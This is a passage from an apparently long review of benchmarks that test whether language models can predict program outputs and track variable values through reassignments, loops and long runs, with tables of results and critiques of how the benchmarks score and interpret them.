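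Even the experts' verdict of sound reasoning is sometimes doubtful. In one example, the function joins the first letters of "an" and "apple" and checks whether the result is "a". The result is "aa", so the answer is False. GraniteCode first answered True. Told that this was wrong, it switched to False but explained that the first letters were "an". In another example, Llama 3.2 had to count the whole numbers from 1 to 3 and from 5 to 8. On its second attempt, it left out 3 and listed only six numbers, but gave the correct total of 7. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska present both as correct answers with sound reasoning, so the true share of flawed reasoning may be higher than they report. The feedback in the first example is also a problem, because telling a model that one of two possible answers is wrong reveals the other.

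A flawed explanation doesn't prove that a model guessed, either. In the printed examples, GraniteCode and Llama 3.2 write the answer first and explain it afterwards, so the explanation can't have produced the answer. SemCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder work through the code first, and they also have the lowest shares of flawed reasoning. This difference in order may account for part of the difference between the models.

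Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also made edits that leave a program's output unchanged, such as renaming a variable, swapping the two branches of an if-statement or turning a for-loop into a while-loop. A model that follows the code should give the same answer each time. No kind of edit moved any model's score by more than 8 points, but different edits changed which programs a model got right. Qwen2.5-Coder got 62.0% of the LiveCodeBench programs right in their original form and 93.1% right in at least one form.

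Orvalho and Kwiatkowska see this as evidence that the model reacts to how code is written. This is probably partly true, but each program could have up to ten edited versions, and a model that is unsure of an answer is more likely to get it right with more chances. Running the model repeatedly on the unedited program would show how much of the rise comes from the extra chances alone.

### What new inputs rule out

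The studies above changed the program. Changing the input instead tests for contamination, because a model that has memorised the published answer can't rely on it for a new input. Spiess and colleagues gave each of 684 CRUXEval programs ten new inputs, made by slightly altering the published input without changing its type. They recorded average accuracy and the share of programs for which a model answered correctly on all ten.

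| Model | Published input | New inputs | All ten new inputs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.3% | 65.1% | 33.5% |

For Gemini 3 Pro, this is strong evidence against memorised answers. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, lost almost 20 points. It got all ten inputs right for only 56.1% of the programs, which Spiess and colleagues see as a sign of unreliable understanding. But requiring ten right answers will lower any imperfect score. If GPT-5.2 had a 79.6% chance on each input independently, it would get all ten right for only about 10% of the programs. The actual figure is much higher, so the model's errors are concentrated in certain programs. It seems to handle some functions with almost any input and struggle with others, a difference that the average score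 doesn't show.

The drop is harder to explain because it had causes besides the changed input. Spiess and colleagues also renamed variables and rewrote the code without changing its output. In a separate run, they changed only the prompt, adding the instructions about exceptions and types.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% | 96.8% | 99.1% |
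| Input | 79.6% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Variable names | 75.8% | 93.9% | 98.4% |
| Form of the code | 76.4% | 87.9% | 95.8% |
| Prompt | 76.2% | 97.1% | 99.4% |

The rows for variable names and form of the code use the full benchmark, where the baseline scores are nearly the same. GPT-5.2 scored 99% only when the prompt, code and input all matched the published version. Any change lowered its score to between 75% and 80%, even when only the prompt was different. We would expect this if GPT-5.2 had memorised the exact published problems and its real ability at these settings was closer to 76%.

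Spiess and colleagues don't test this explanation. They suspect that GPT-5 Nano is a compressed version of a larger model and that compression made it less sensitive to such changes. They also used the default settings for all three commercial models, so the results don't show how GPT-5.2 would do with more reasoning.

The extended version of Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's study reports that the best commercial models lost up to 70% under edits that preserve a program's output, but Gemini 3 Pro lost less than 4 points under similar edits in Spiess and colleagues' test. Until someone explains the difference, the 70% figure is weak evidence about what these models can do.

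Testing a model on new inputs rules out memorised answers, but the model may still have seen the function before. Gu and colleagues trained Code Llama 34B on nearly 140,000 examples, half of which used CRUXEval's own functions with different inputs. The model then matched GPT-4, but its accuracy levelled off below 70%. Training on the functions was evidently not enough for it to answer correctly on every new input. Seeing them may well have helped, but the experiment doesn't separate that benefit from the benefit of general practice at the task.

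New inputs can also produce the same output as the original input. The function in the 6173 example returns 'Not found' for every number above 999, so a model could give the right answer for ten new large numbers without using the numbers.

A stricter test uses only programs published after a model's training data ended, which the model can't have seen. Yang and colleagues compared programming contest solutions from before and after the models' cutoff dates. DeepSeek-Coder 33B's score fell from 46.8% on older solutions to 34.5% on newer ones, while GPT-4o's fell only from 91.2% to 89.4%. Differences in difficulty between the two periods may explain part of these drops. Small edits to the newer programs lowered GPT-4o's score further, to 79.6%. Yang and colleagues suggest that new code written by people still follows common patterns, so a program the model hasn't seen can resemble programs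 in its training data. The reasoning models scored above 95% on old, new and altered programs, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for their results.

### When plus means minus

Changing what the symbols mean is an even stronger way to prevent a model from relying on familiar code. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* with PLSemanticsBench, a test that uses a simplified version of C. They adapted 162 short programs from coding problems and replaced meaningful variable names with random strings. Each prompt contains a program and formal rules that define every operation. The model must give the final value of every variable, and one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong.

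In one version of the test, the rules swap the meanings of familiar symbols, so + means subtraction and - means addition. They also swap < with > and "and" with "or". Another version keeps the usual operations but replaces their symbols with rare characters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script. Both versions require the model to consult the rules, but only the swapped symbols conflict with what it has learned.

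| Model | Usual symbols | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, chain of thought | 77% | 8% | 56% |
| QwQ-32B | 98% | 71% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

Qwen2.5 32B lost 21 points with unfamiliar symbols and 69 with swapped ones, so having to look up operations explains only a small part of the larger drop. Most of these models could also match single rules to plain English descriptions almost perfectly, so they could read the notation. Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that models often rely on the meanings they learned in training, even when the prompt overrides them.

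This supports their claim about rules, but it is much weaker evidence about variable tracking. A model that keeps reading + as addition can update every variable faithfully and still end with the wrong values. QwQ-32B is the clearest case. Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in two formal notations. With the usual symbols, QwQ scored 98% in both, but with swapped meanings it scored 71% in one and 7% in the other. The programs required the same variable tracking each time, so losing track of variables is unlikely to explain the difference.

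Another of their tasks supports the same conclusion. The model had to list the rules that apply in programs where no variable changes until the final step, so there was almost nothing to track. Swapping the meanings still lowered o3-mini's score from 93% to 65%.

High scores with the usual symbols don't fully establish that a model tracked the variables. The programs come from well-known coding problems, so a model may recognise an algorithm even when its variables have random names. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% score when the symbols' meanings were swapped is more convincing, because remembering what a familiar algorithm normally returns would usually produce the wrong answer. For short programs like these, that score is some of the best evidence that a model can carry out unfamiliar steps and keep track of the results.

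### How to isolate variable tracking

A better test would make different mistakes lead to different answers. For example, a program could set x to 10, then run `x = x + 4` and `x = x - 1`, in a language where plus and minus have swapped meanings. The correct result is 7. The table shows the answer a model would give if it used the usual meanings, if it lost the first update and applied the second to 10, or if it did both.

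| | Keeps the first update | Loses the first update |
|---|---|---|
| New meanings | 7 | 11 |
| Usual meanings | 13 | 9 |

An answer of 13 suggests that the model tracked x correctly but ignored the new rules, while 11 suggests that it followed the new rules but tracked x incorrectly. Counting only right answers would put 13, 11 and 9 in the same category. A single answer is weak evidence, since a model can reach any number by accident, but a consistent pattern over many programs would be hard to explain otherwise.

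Researchers can also compare closely matched programs. These three all print 13:

```
# A: the last operation alone
print(14 - 1)

# B: a new name for each value
a = 10
b = a + 4
c = b - 1
print(c)

# C: one name, reassigned
x = 10
x = x + 4
x = x - 1
print(x)
```

A model that fails A has a problem with arithmetic or the answer format. If it solves A but fails B, it has trouble carrying a result from one line to the next. If it solves both but fails C, the likely cause is reassignment, because B and C contain the same calculations in the same order. Any current model would probably solve all three programs at this length, so a real test would need longer versions and many random numbers.

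The same comparison works for strings and library functions. If a model can't determine whether 'uMeGndkGh' ends in 'kG' when asked directly, its failure on a program containing that check doesn't show whether it tracked the variables. The prompt should also allow every kind of correct answer, including that the program raises an exception.

To make right answers more informative, the programs should be new and unlike standard algorithms, as Yang and colleagues' random combinations of operations are. Each program needs several inputs with clearly different outputs, so that always guessing the same answer fails. Running the unchanged problem several times would show how much a model's answers vary on their own, so that this variation isn't mistaken for the effect of an edit.

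Even with these controls, a correct final output doesn't prove that the model tracked every variable. A variable may be wrong at some point without affecting the result, two mistakes may cancel out, and the model can get the result of some loops from a formula without following each pass. The final output also doesn't show at which step a value first went wrong. To find that step, researchers have to ask the model for the values of variables at earlier points in the program.

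## Can models report the values of variables partway through a program?

Asking a model for a variable's value after a chosen line can reveal errors that the final output hides, as in this program:

```
1  price = 80
2  price = price - 15
3  price = price * 2
4  print(price > 100)
```

After line 3, price is 130, so the program prints True. A model that misses the update in line 2 doubles 80 instead of 65 and gets 160, but it still answers True. If it is asked for the value of price after line 3, its answer of 160 reveals the error and points to line 2. A model is also much less likely to guess the value of price correctly than to guess correctly between True and False.

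Asking about intermediate values can also help distinguish between mistakes that produce the same output. In the earlier example with negative indexes, GPT-4's wrong list was consistent with both losing an update and misreading the loop's positions. Asking for i on the first pass would help to tell these apart, because the correct value is -4 and a model that counted positions from the front would answer 1.

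However, researchers usually ask the model each question separately. A correct answer shows that the model can work out a value when asked for it, but not that it did so while predicting the program's output.

### Four questions about one line

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, built an early test of this kind, called REval. They ran programs from HumanEval and from ClassEval, a collection of handwritten Python classes, and recorded each step. The model gets a program, an input and a chosen line, and answers four questions:

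- Does this line run?
- What are the value and type of a certain variable after the line has run?
- Which line runs next?
- What is the program's output?

For the value question, Chen, Li and colleagues skipped simple assignments such as `a = 0` and kept those such as `a += 1`, which adds 1 to the current value. For the questions about which lines run, they preferred the last line of a block, where the program may branch. They tested 15 models on 3,152 problems, mostly with direct prediction.

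| Model | Line runs? | Variable's value and type | Next line | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 88.4% | 71.4% | 57.7% | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 61.8% | 51.6% | 48.6% | 60.7% |
| Code Llama 34B | 61.5% | 47.5% | 29.2% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.5% | 35.2% | 35.8% | 51.5% |
| Average of all 15 | 61.0% | 35.6% | 19.4% | 61.8% |

All 15 models predicted outputs better than variable values, which would be surprising if they worked out the outputs by following the variables. One likely reason is that HumanEval's functions come with a description and sample results, so a model can often work out the output without following the code. The value question is also stricter, because the model has to get the type right too.

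A small experiment with Code Llama 7B fits the first explanation. When the model reasoned in writing, its score on variable values rose from 25.1% to 33.4%, but its score on program outputs fell from 62.6% to 55.8%. Working through the code seems to have helped it find the values but replaced a method that worked better for predicting outputs.

The output scores also depend on the prompt. *CodeMind* (2024) compares its own output predictions with REval's for the same programs and models. Every model did better in CodeMind, which its developers attribute to clearer instructions and a better example in the prompt.

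### A right output after a wrong value

Chen, Li and colleagues treat the four questions as a sequence in which each answer depends on the one before. In their view, a model that can't give a variable's value shouldn't be able to predict which line runs next or what the program outputs. Their Incremental Consistency score gives credit only if no right answer follows a wrong one.

| Line runs? | Value | Next line | Output | Credit |
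|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | right | 100 |
| right | right | right | wrong | 50 |
| right | right | wrong | wrong | 25 |
| right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 12.5 |
| any other pattern | | | | 0 |

A model therefore gets no credit for a correct output after a wrong value, even if it also answered the other two questions correctly. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 42.5, GPT-3.5-Turbo 20.6, and every open model less than 20. If GPT-4-Turbo's results on the four questions had been independent, its accuracies would have given a score of about 35, so the results were related, but not very closely.

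The score is a poor measure of consistency, though. A model that gets all four questions wrong is perfectly consistent but receives no credit. Across the models, the score correlated with average accuracy at 0.94, so it adds little information.

The assumption that each answer depends on the one before is also doubtful. Chen, Li and colleagues discuss a function that finds the largest prime factor of a number. This is its main part:

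```
largest = 1
for j in range(2, n + 1):
    if n % j == 0 and is_prime(j):
        largest = max(largest, j)
return largest
```

The question was which line runs after the assignment inside the loop when n is 15. The answer is the `for` line, because that assignment runs only when j is 3 or 5 and the loop continues to 15. GPT-4-Turbo got this right, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and Code Llama 34B chose the `return` line. The value of `largest` doesn't affect which line comes next, so a model could have the wrong value and still choose the `for` line without contradicting itself. It would get no credit in that case.

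The same example shows why a question has to specify the exact moment: the variable largest is 3 after the assignment first runs and 5 after it runs again. REval's formal definition of the value question specifies a line but not which pass through the loop. Later tests are more precise. For example, the 2026 benchmark by Chen, Bucur and colleagues tests the same variables at fixed checkpoints inside and after a loop.

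### Strong models with poor intermediate answers

In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models and found a much larger gap between performance on outputs and on intermediate values. They used 255 programs, all written by language models, that solve 60 problems from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. Programs for the same problem produce the same outputs in different ways.

Five models also wrote 243 "probes", Gao and colleagues' term for questions about intermediate steps. The models were given the recorded execution trace and had to pick the step where a mistake was most likely. Human experts checked the questions. One sample question gives a row of numbers, [10, -1, 5], and asks for the value of a running total when the loop stops at -1.

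In the table below, a problem counts toward the output score only if the model predicts the right output for every program and every test input. The probe score is the share of a problem's probes that the model answers correctly, averaged over all problems. "Direct" refers to a prompt that asks only for the answer, and "CoT" to one that asks for a chain of thought.

| Model | Outputs, direct | Probes, direct | Outputs, CoT | Probes, CoT |
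|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6% | 19.0% | 87.9% | 64.9% |
| o3 | 83.5% | 9.7% | 82.4% | 67.6% |
| Claude 4.5 | 65.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.0% | 68.0% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 41.8% | 27.7% | 51.7% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.0% | 62.9% | 34.1% | 63.3% |
| Claude 3.7 | 12.1% | 61.9% | 56.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3 | 5.5% | 9.4% | 12.1% | 18.9% |

With the direct prompt, GPT-5 nearly always predicted the right output but answered only 19.0% of the probes correctly. Gao and colleagues call this superficial execution and conclude that models often reach the right output by taking shortcuts instead of following the intermediate steps.

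Other numbers in the table make this conclusion less certain. With the direct prompt, Claude 3.7 answered 61.9% of the probes correctly, more than three times GPT-5's share, although Claude 3.7 was far worse at predicting outputs. It's hard to believe that GPT-5 is that much worse at finding a variable's value. There was also no problem for which GPT-5 or o3 answered every probe correctly. A mismatch between their answers and the expected format could produce such a result. GPT-5.2's failure to name exceptions in Spiess and colleagues' test had a similar cause.

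With a chain of thought, seven of the eight models got between 63.0% and 67.6% of the probes right, even though their output scores ranged from 34.1% to 87.9%. This narrow range is also suspicious, because models of such different strength would rarely score so similarly unless something about the questions limited them all, such as unclear wording or wrong reference answers.

Problems with higher probe scores did not tend to have higher output scores either. Gao and colleagues multiply the two scores for each problem and average the results. For Claude 4.5 with a chain of thought, this average was 43.9%. If the two scores were unrelated, it would equal the product of their averages, 68.1% × 64.2%, or 43.8%. If probe errors mostly came from losing track of variables, problems with more of these errors should also have more wrong outputs.

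Gao and colleagues sort the probes into arithmetic, logic, state and boundary questions, where "state" means following a variable's history over many steps. They see the average direct score of 46.0% on state probes as a sign that models can't keep a lasting memory of updates. But the averages for arithmetic (44.5%) and logic (45.0%) were slightly lower, and a typical probe belongs to two categories. The test size is also inconsistent, since the strict scores are all multiples of 1/91 and can't come from 60 problems. CoRE shows that a high output score doesn't guarantee good intermediate answers, but it is weak evidence about why.

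### Code from real projects

Most of the programs in REval and CoRE are solutions to exercises. *CodeSense* (2025) takes its 4,495 questions from 744 real projects in Python, C and Java. Roy, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built the benchmark, ran the projects' code and recorded the variables with debugging tools. The breakdown in their conference slides adds up to slightly fewer questions, 4,483:

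| What the question covers | Number |
|---|---|
| One statement | 1,030 |
| A block of statements | 2,591 |
| A whole function | 476 |
| A loop, such as a value after the second pass | 105 |
| Whether the program takes a branch | 232 |
| Whether two pointers refer to the same place | 49 |

Statement questions provide the values of the variables just before the statement runs. In one example, offset is 14 and the model has to give the result of `round(offset, -1)`, which rounds to the nearest ten, so the correct answer is 10. The model doesn't have to remember any earlier change, so a wrong answer reflects an error in applying the operation rather than in tracking variables.

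The models did best on statements with constants or true-or-false results and worst on calls to library functions. The reasoning models tested had no significant advantage on single statements.

Block questions require the model to carry values from one statement to the next. The slides illustrate this with a variable that the program reassigns twice, shown here without a few irrelevant lines:

```
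def calc(x, y):
    val = x - y
    val = abs(val) * 2
    val = val + 10
    return val
```

For x = 5 and y = 15, val is -10 after the first statement. The second statement takes the absolute value with abs and doubles it to get 20, and the third makes it 30. A model that skips the second update would answer 0, and one that applies every update but ignores abs would answer -10.

Even on single-statement blocks, the models' accuracy was below 50% in Python and below 30% in C. The best model, Claude 3.5, fell to about 20% on three-statement Python blocks. Roy and colleagues attribute the low block scores to trouble with both individual statements and variable tracking.

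The models also struggled to give the values of variables in loops. They did well on the branch and pointer questions, but each of those has only two possible answers.

Real code was much harder for the models than CRUXEval. These are the output scores of three open models on both tests:

| Model | CRUXEval | CodeSense |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 75% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52% | 27% |
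| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 50% | 30% |

Library calls probably account for some of the drop, since they were the hardest single statements. Real projects contain many more library calls and complicated objects than CRUXEval's short functions, so the drop isn't necessarily due to variable tracking.

CodeSense's scores are also out of date. The slides, from a 2026 conference, cover 14 models. The commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) date from 2024, and the newest open ones, such as Qwen3, date from 2025. Current models may do far better on the same questions.

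Results on a newer benchmark suggest that real code can still be difficult. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) describes SWE-FLUX, which uses complete projects such as the plotting library Matplotlib. A typical question is about a run with 603 function calls and nearly 4,000 executed lines. Five models averaged 25.5% on questions about the program state during a single test run, and the best scored 48.1%. On questions that combine several test runs, the average was 33.6%. A model has to find the relevant code in several files before it can follow any variable, so these scores don't measure variable tracking alone.

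### Which part of the state goes wrong

In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained language models to imitate a debugger without running the code. A debugger is a tool that pauses a running program and shows its variables. They scored whether a model knew its place in the program separately from whether it got the variables right. An overall score wouldn't distinguish a model that lost its place from one that knew its place but got the variables wrong.

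The model receives the program, its current state and a command. If the command is a step, the model predicts the next state. If it is a breakpoint, the model predicts the state when the program next reaches a chosen line. Each prediction includes the line, the type of event (such as a function call or a return), the local variables (those that belong to the running function), and any value the function returns or error it raises.

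Beck and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, starting from Meta's Code World Model, and smaller 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch. The large model predicted the complete next state correctly more than 90% of the time for the main commands. All the models reliably predicted lines and events, and most of their mistakes were in the local variables and in the returned values or errors. The small models were especially weak when they had to jump ahead several lines, again mainly because they got variables wrong.

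This seems to contradict the results from REval, where GPT-4-Turbo was better at giving a variable's value (71.4%) than at naming the next line (57.7%). The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. REval concentrates on lines where the program may branch, whereas most steps in a debugger lead to the following line. Beck and colleagues' models were also trained on a huge number of traces, so we can't infer from their results how an ordinary model's errors are divided between variable values and next lines.

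Predicting the line is also easier because it has to be one of the lines in the program, while a variable can have almost any value. As in DexBench, a wrong value often leaves the path unchanged, so a model can get the value wrong and still predict the right line.

The two kinds of command also differ in how much the model has to write. After most steps it lists only the variables that changed, but after a jump to a breakpoint it has to list every local variable. All of that text has to be exactly right, so the longer lists may partly explain the lower scores on jumps.

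### One wrong variable or one wrong state?

A test that asks for several variables can score each one separately or mark the whole state wrong if any variable is wrong. The two methods can give very different scores for the same answers. If a model gets each of n variables right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole state right with probability pⁿ. For ten variables at 95% each, that is about 60%.

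| Accuracy per variable | 3 variables | 10 variables | 30 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

A model that scores 60% on whole states may therefore be right about almost every variable. Thimmaiah and colleagues score their test with swapped symbols this way, so scores would drop as programs gain variables even if a model stayed equally accurate on each one.

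However, the errors are often not independent. If a program sets y to x + 1 and z to y * 2, a model with the wrong value for x will usually get y and z wrong as well. Some programs are also harder than others, and an answer in an unreadable format counts as wrong for every variable. Because errors occur together, more states are completely right than the formula predicts. If the ten variables were always right or wrong together, the whole-state score would be 95%.

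The whole-state score can also be lower than 60%. If no two errors fall in the same state, ten variables that are each wrong 5% of the time make 50% of the states wrong. So 95% accuracy on each of ten variables is compatible with any whole-state score from 50% to 95%.

In CoRE's results, GPT-5 with a chain of thought answered 64.9% of the probes correctly on average, but it got every probe right for only 26.4% of the problems. If every problem had four probes and errors were independent, it would get every probe right for about 18% of the problems. The actual share is higher, which suggests that the errors cluster in certain problems. However, the number of probes varies between problems, which affects the comparison.

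Averaging accuracy across variables can hide poor tracking of the variables that change. Suppose a program sets nine variables once and keeps changing the tenth. A model that always gets the nine right but gets the tenth right only half the time averages 95%. Separate scores for changed and unchanged variables would reveal this weakness, but neither the average nor the whole-state score does.

### Reassigned variables in code without loops

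These results show that models make mistakes in code that contains reassignments, but hardly any show that reassignment is the cause. REval's value question comes closest to showing this, because it favours variables that change. But GPT-4-Turbo's 71.4% on this question includes lines inside loops, and the model dates from early 2024.

*CodeSense* has the more relevant short blocks, and Claude 3.5 got about 20% of those with three statements right. Errors on individual statements are enough to explain accuracy this low, so it isn't strong evidence that models also lose updates. No model reached 50% on one statement in Python. If a model has at most a 50% chance of handling each statement, and all three have to be right, we would expect it to get no more than 12.5% of three-statement blocks right. Claude 3.5 did better than that. This estimate is rough, since the statements differ in difficulty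 and a mistake in one doesn't always affect the value asked for.

Newer models can handle reassignment in short programs when they have room to reason. In Thimmaiah and colleagues' test with the usual symbols, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro had near-perfect scores, which they couldn't have achieved if they regularly lost updates.

Much less is known about direct prediction. REval, CoRE and CodeSense don't compare matched programs with and without reassignment, so they can't show how often a current model misses a reassignment in loop-free code when it has to answer immediately.

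## What happens to accuracy in loops and long runs?

A loop can reassign the same variable hundreds of times, and a model can make a mistake at each update. If the model gets each update right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets n updates in a row right with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% accuracy per update, the chance of completing 1,000 updates without an error is about 37%.

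| Accuracy per update | 10 updates | 100 updates | 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The formula assumes that every update is equally hard, but numbers often grow as a loop runs, and adding to a long number is harder than adding to a short one. It also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful because a model that misreads the body of a loop will usually repeat the error on every pass. If a model misreads the loop body in 20% of programs and makes no other mistakes, it will score 80% whether the loop runs ten times or ten thousand.

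The formula also treats every error as permanent. In a loop that finds the largest number in a list, a later, larger number can overwrite a wrong value, so the final answer is still right. Some updates don't affect the answer at all. *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2024) tested models on programs of 20 and 30 lines in which the requested variable depended on as few as five lines. GPT-4 could take advantage of this, and its accuracy dropped as the number of relevant lines approached the length of the program.

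Finally, the formula assumes that the model works through the updates one by one, but many loops have a shortcut to the answer.

### One program, two inputs and two checkpoints

The best recent data on long runs come from Chen and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.0% for short runs and 77.0% for longer ones. The benchmark has 400 cases built from 371 Python and C++ programs. Of the cases, 318 use solutions to hard problems from LiveCodeBench, 22 come from a second collection of programming contests, and 30 use textbook algorithms. The other 30 run the same function from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, on different inputs.

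Each case has four tasks:

- Predict the final output for an input that leads to a short run.
- Predict the final output of the same program for an input that leads to a longer run.
- Give the values of certain variables at a checkpoint inside a loop during the longer run.
- Give the values of the same variables immediately after that loop ends.

For the checkpoint tasks, Chen and colleagues insert a few lines that print the variables and stop the program. These lines are included in the model's input and mark the exact moment in question. At least one of the variables has to change between the two checkpoints, so a model can't pass both tasks by giving the same answer twice.

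Four models were tested with high reasoning, and three of them were tested again with reasoning off, or at its minimal level for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had no tools and gave one answer per task.

| Model and reasoning | Short run | Longer run | Inside the loop | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
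| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Models scored much higher with reasoning. Over all four tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 74.8% with high reasoning to 25.2% with minimal reasoning. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 63.8% to 8.6% and Qwen3.8 from 39.4% to 6.3%. These gaps aren't strictly comparable, because each company decides how much computation "high" means.

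Without reasoning, Qwen3.8 predicted about as many outputs correctly on longer runs as on short ones, but got no checkpoints right in 800 attempts. If it had found the outputs by following the loops, it should have got at least a few checkpoints right. It probably guessed outputs that have few possible values, such as "Yes" or "No".

The checkpoint tasks are harder for reasons besides tracking. They usually ask for several values, and one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. The model also has to interpret the inserted lines and write its answer in a structured format. The gap between 77.0% and 63.5% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol got the remaining outputs right without tracking the program's state.

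### The NetworkX cases

The models failed almost every task on the NetworkX function, which uses a method called network simplex to find the cheapest way to send goods through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning solved 6 of the 120 tasks, all of them predictions of final outputs, and the other six settings solved none. Chen and colleagues caution that a single function can't represent all library code.

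These 30 cases lower every score in the table because they make up 7.5% of each task. On the other 370, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each got at least 98.9% of the short runs right. On the longer runs of the same programs, GPT-5.6 Sol got 82% to 83% right and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 77%. The best models' errors on the longer runs therefore don't come from a general inability to read these programs.

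The cases outside NetworkX also allow a rough check of the compounding formula. In the one case that Chen and colleagues print in detail, the checkpoint inside the loop comes after half of the passes. If this is typical, the formula predicts that a model's accuracy at the end will be the square of its accuracy at the checkpoint. GPT-5.6 Sol got 70.8% of the states right at the checkpoint, which predicts about 50% at the end, but it actually got 68.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell further, from 57.0% to 43.0%, but the formula predicts about 33%.

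So most failures apparently weren't slips that were equally likely on every pass. A misread program or input would fit the results better, because it would usually make the answers at both checkpoints wrong.

### What else changes when the input changes

Both final-output tasks use the same program, so Chen and colleagues could count how often a model was right on one input and wrong on the other. In 528 of the 2,397 pairs of answers for Python programs, the model was right on the short run and wrong on the longer one. The reverse happened in 147 pairs. Accuracy was therefore 15.9 percentage points lower on the longer runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.1 to 20.1.

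Nearly all the evidence comes from the models with high reasoning, which had 339 changes for the worse and only 26 for the better. The settings with minimal or no reasoning had 189 changes for the worse and 121 for the better. Because so many answers in those settings improved on a longer run, how easy a particular output is to guess probably matters more there than the length of the run.

The pairs don't isolate the effect of run length, though, because the branches taken, the numbers and the length of the answer can also change with the input. A model that reliably multiplies two-digit numbers may fail on ten-digit ones after the same number of steps. Chen and colleagues ran no controls in which only the number of passes through the loop changed.

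Chen and colleagues tried to separate some of these factors statistically. One measure was cumulative state load, which adds up the size of the program state over all steps of a run. A program that holds five values for 100 steps would have a load of 500. When they pooled all four tasks, higher load was associated with more errors in 14 of 15 sets of Python results. This pooled result is misleading, because the tasks differ in difficulty for other reasons and every program appears four times.

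A second analysis avoided this by comparing predictions on the same kind of task with the same model setting, while controlling for the length of the run and the largest size of the state. Doubling the load then multiplied the odds of an error (the chance of a wrong answer divided by the chance of a right one) by 0.86, with a 95% interval of 0.73 to 1.01. There is no sign here that load increases errors beyond the effects of length and size, but the test is weak because those two measures almost completely determine load.

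In the same analysis without load, doubling the length of the run multiplied the odds of an error by only 1.05. This is more surprising, because the odds would at least double if errors compounded. A model that gets a run right with probability q would then get one twice as long right with probability q², so the odds of an error would rise from (1 − q)/q to (1 − q²)/q², a factor of 1 + 1/q, which is always at least 2.

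These results clearly don't fit a single error rate per step shared by all programs. Longer runs could still make errors more likely, because the analysis compares different programs on the same task, and a program with a very long run may simply repeat an easy operation. The number of possible paths through a program's code didn't consistently predict errors either.

### When 1,002 updates follow a formula

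The case that Chen and colleagues print in detail is a solution to a contest problem called abc310_e. This is its main loop, with fewer variables but the same behaviour:

```
zeros = ones = total = 0
for ch in s:
    if ch == "0":
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    total = total + ones
print(total)
```

Python works out both values on the right of an assignment before it changes either variable. For the short input, 00110, the loop runs five times and the program prints 9. The longer input repeats 01 until it has 1,002 characters, and the program prints 251,502. Tracking every pass would take 1,002 updates of `total`, but the first eight passes already contain a pattern:

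| Pass | Character | zeros | ones | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 18 |
| 8 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 20 |

Even-numbered passes add 2 to the total, and odd-numbered passes add 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The pattern continues because each "0" sets `zeros` to 1, so the following "1" sets `ones` to 2 and moves the old value of `ones` into `zeros`. The next "0" adds the two variables, which gives the old value of `ones` plus 2.

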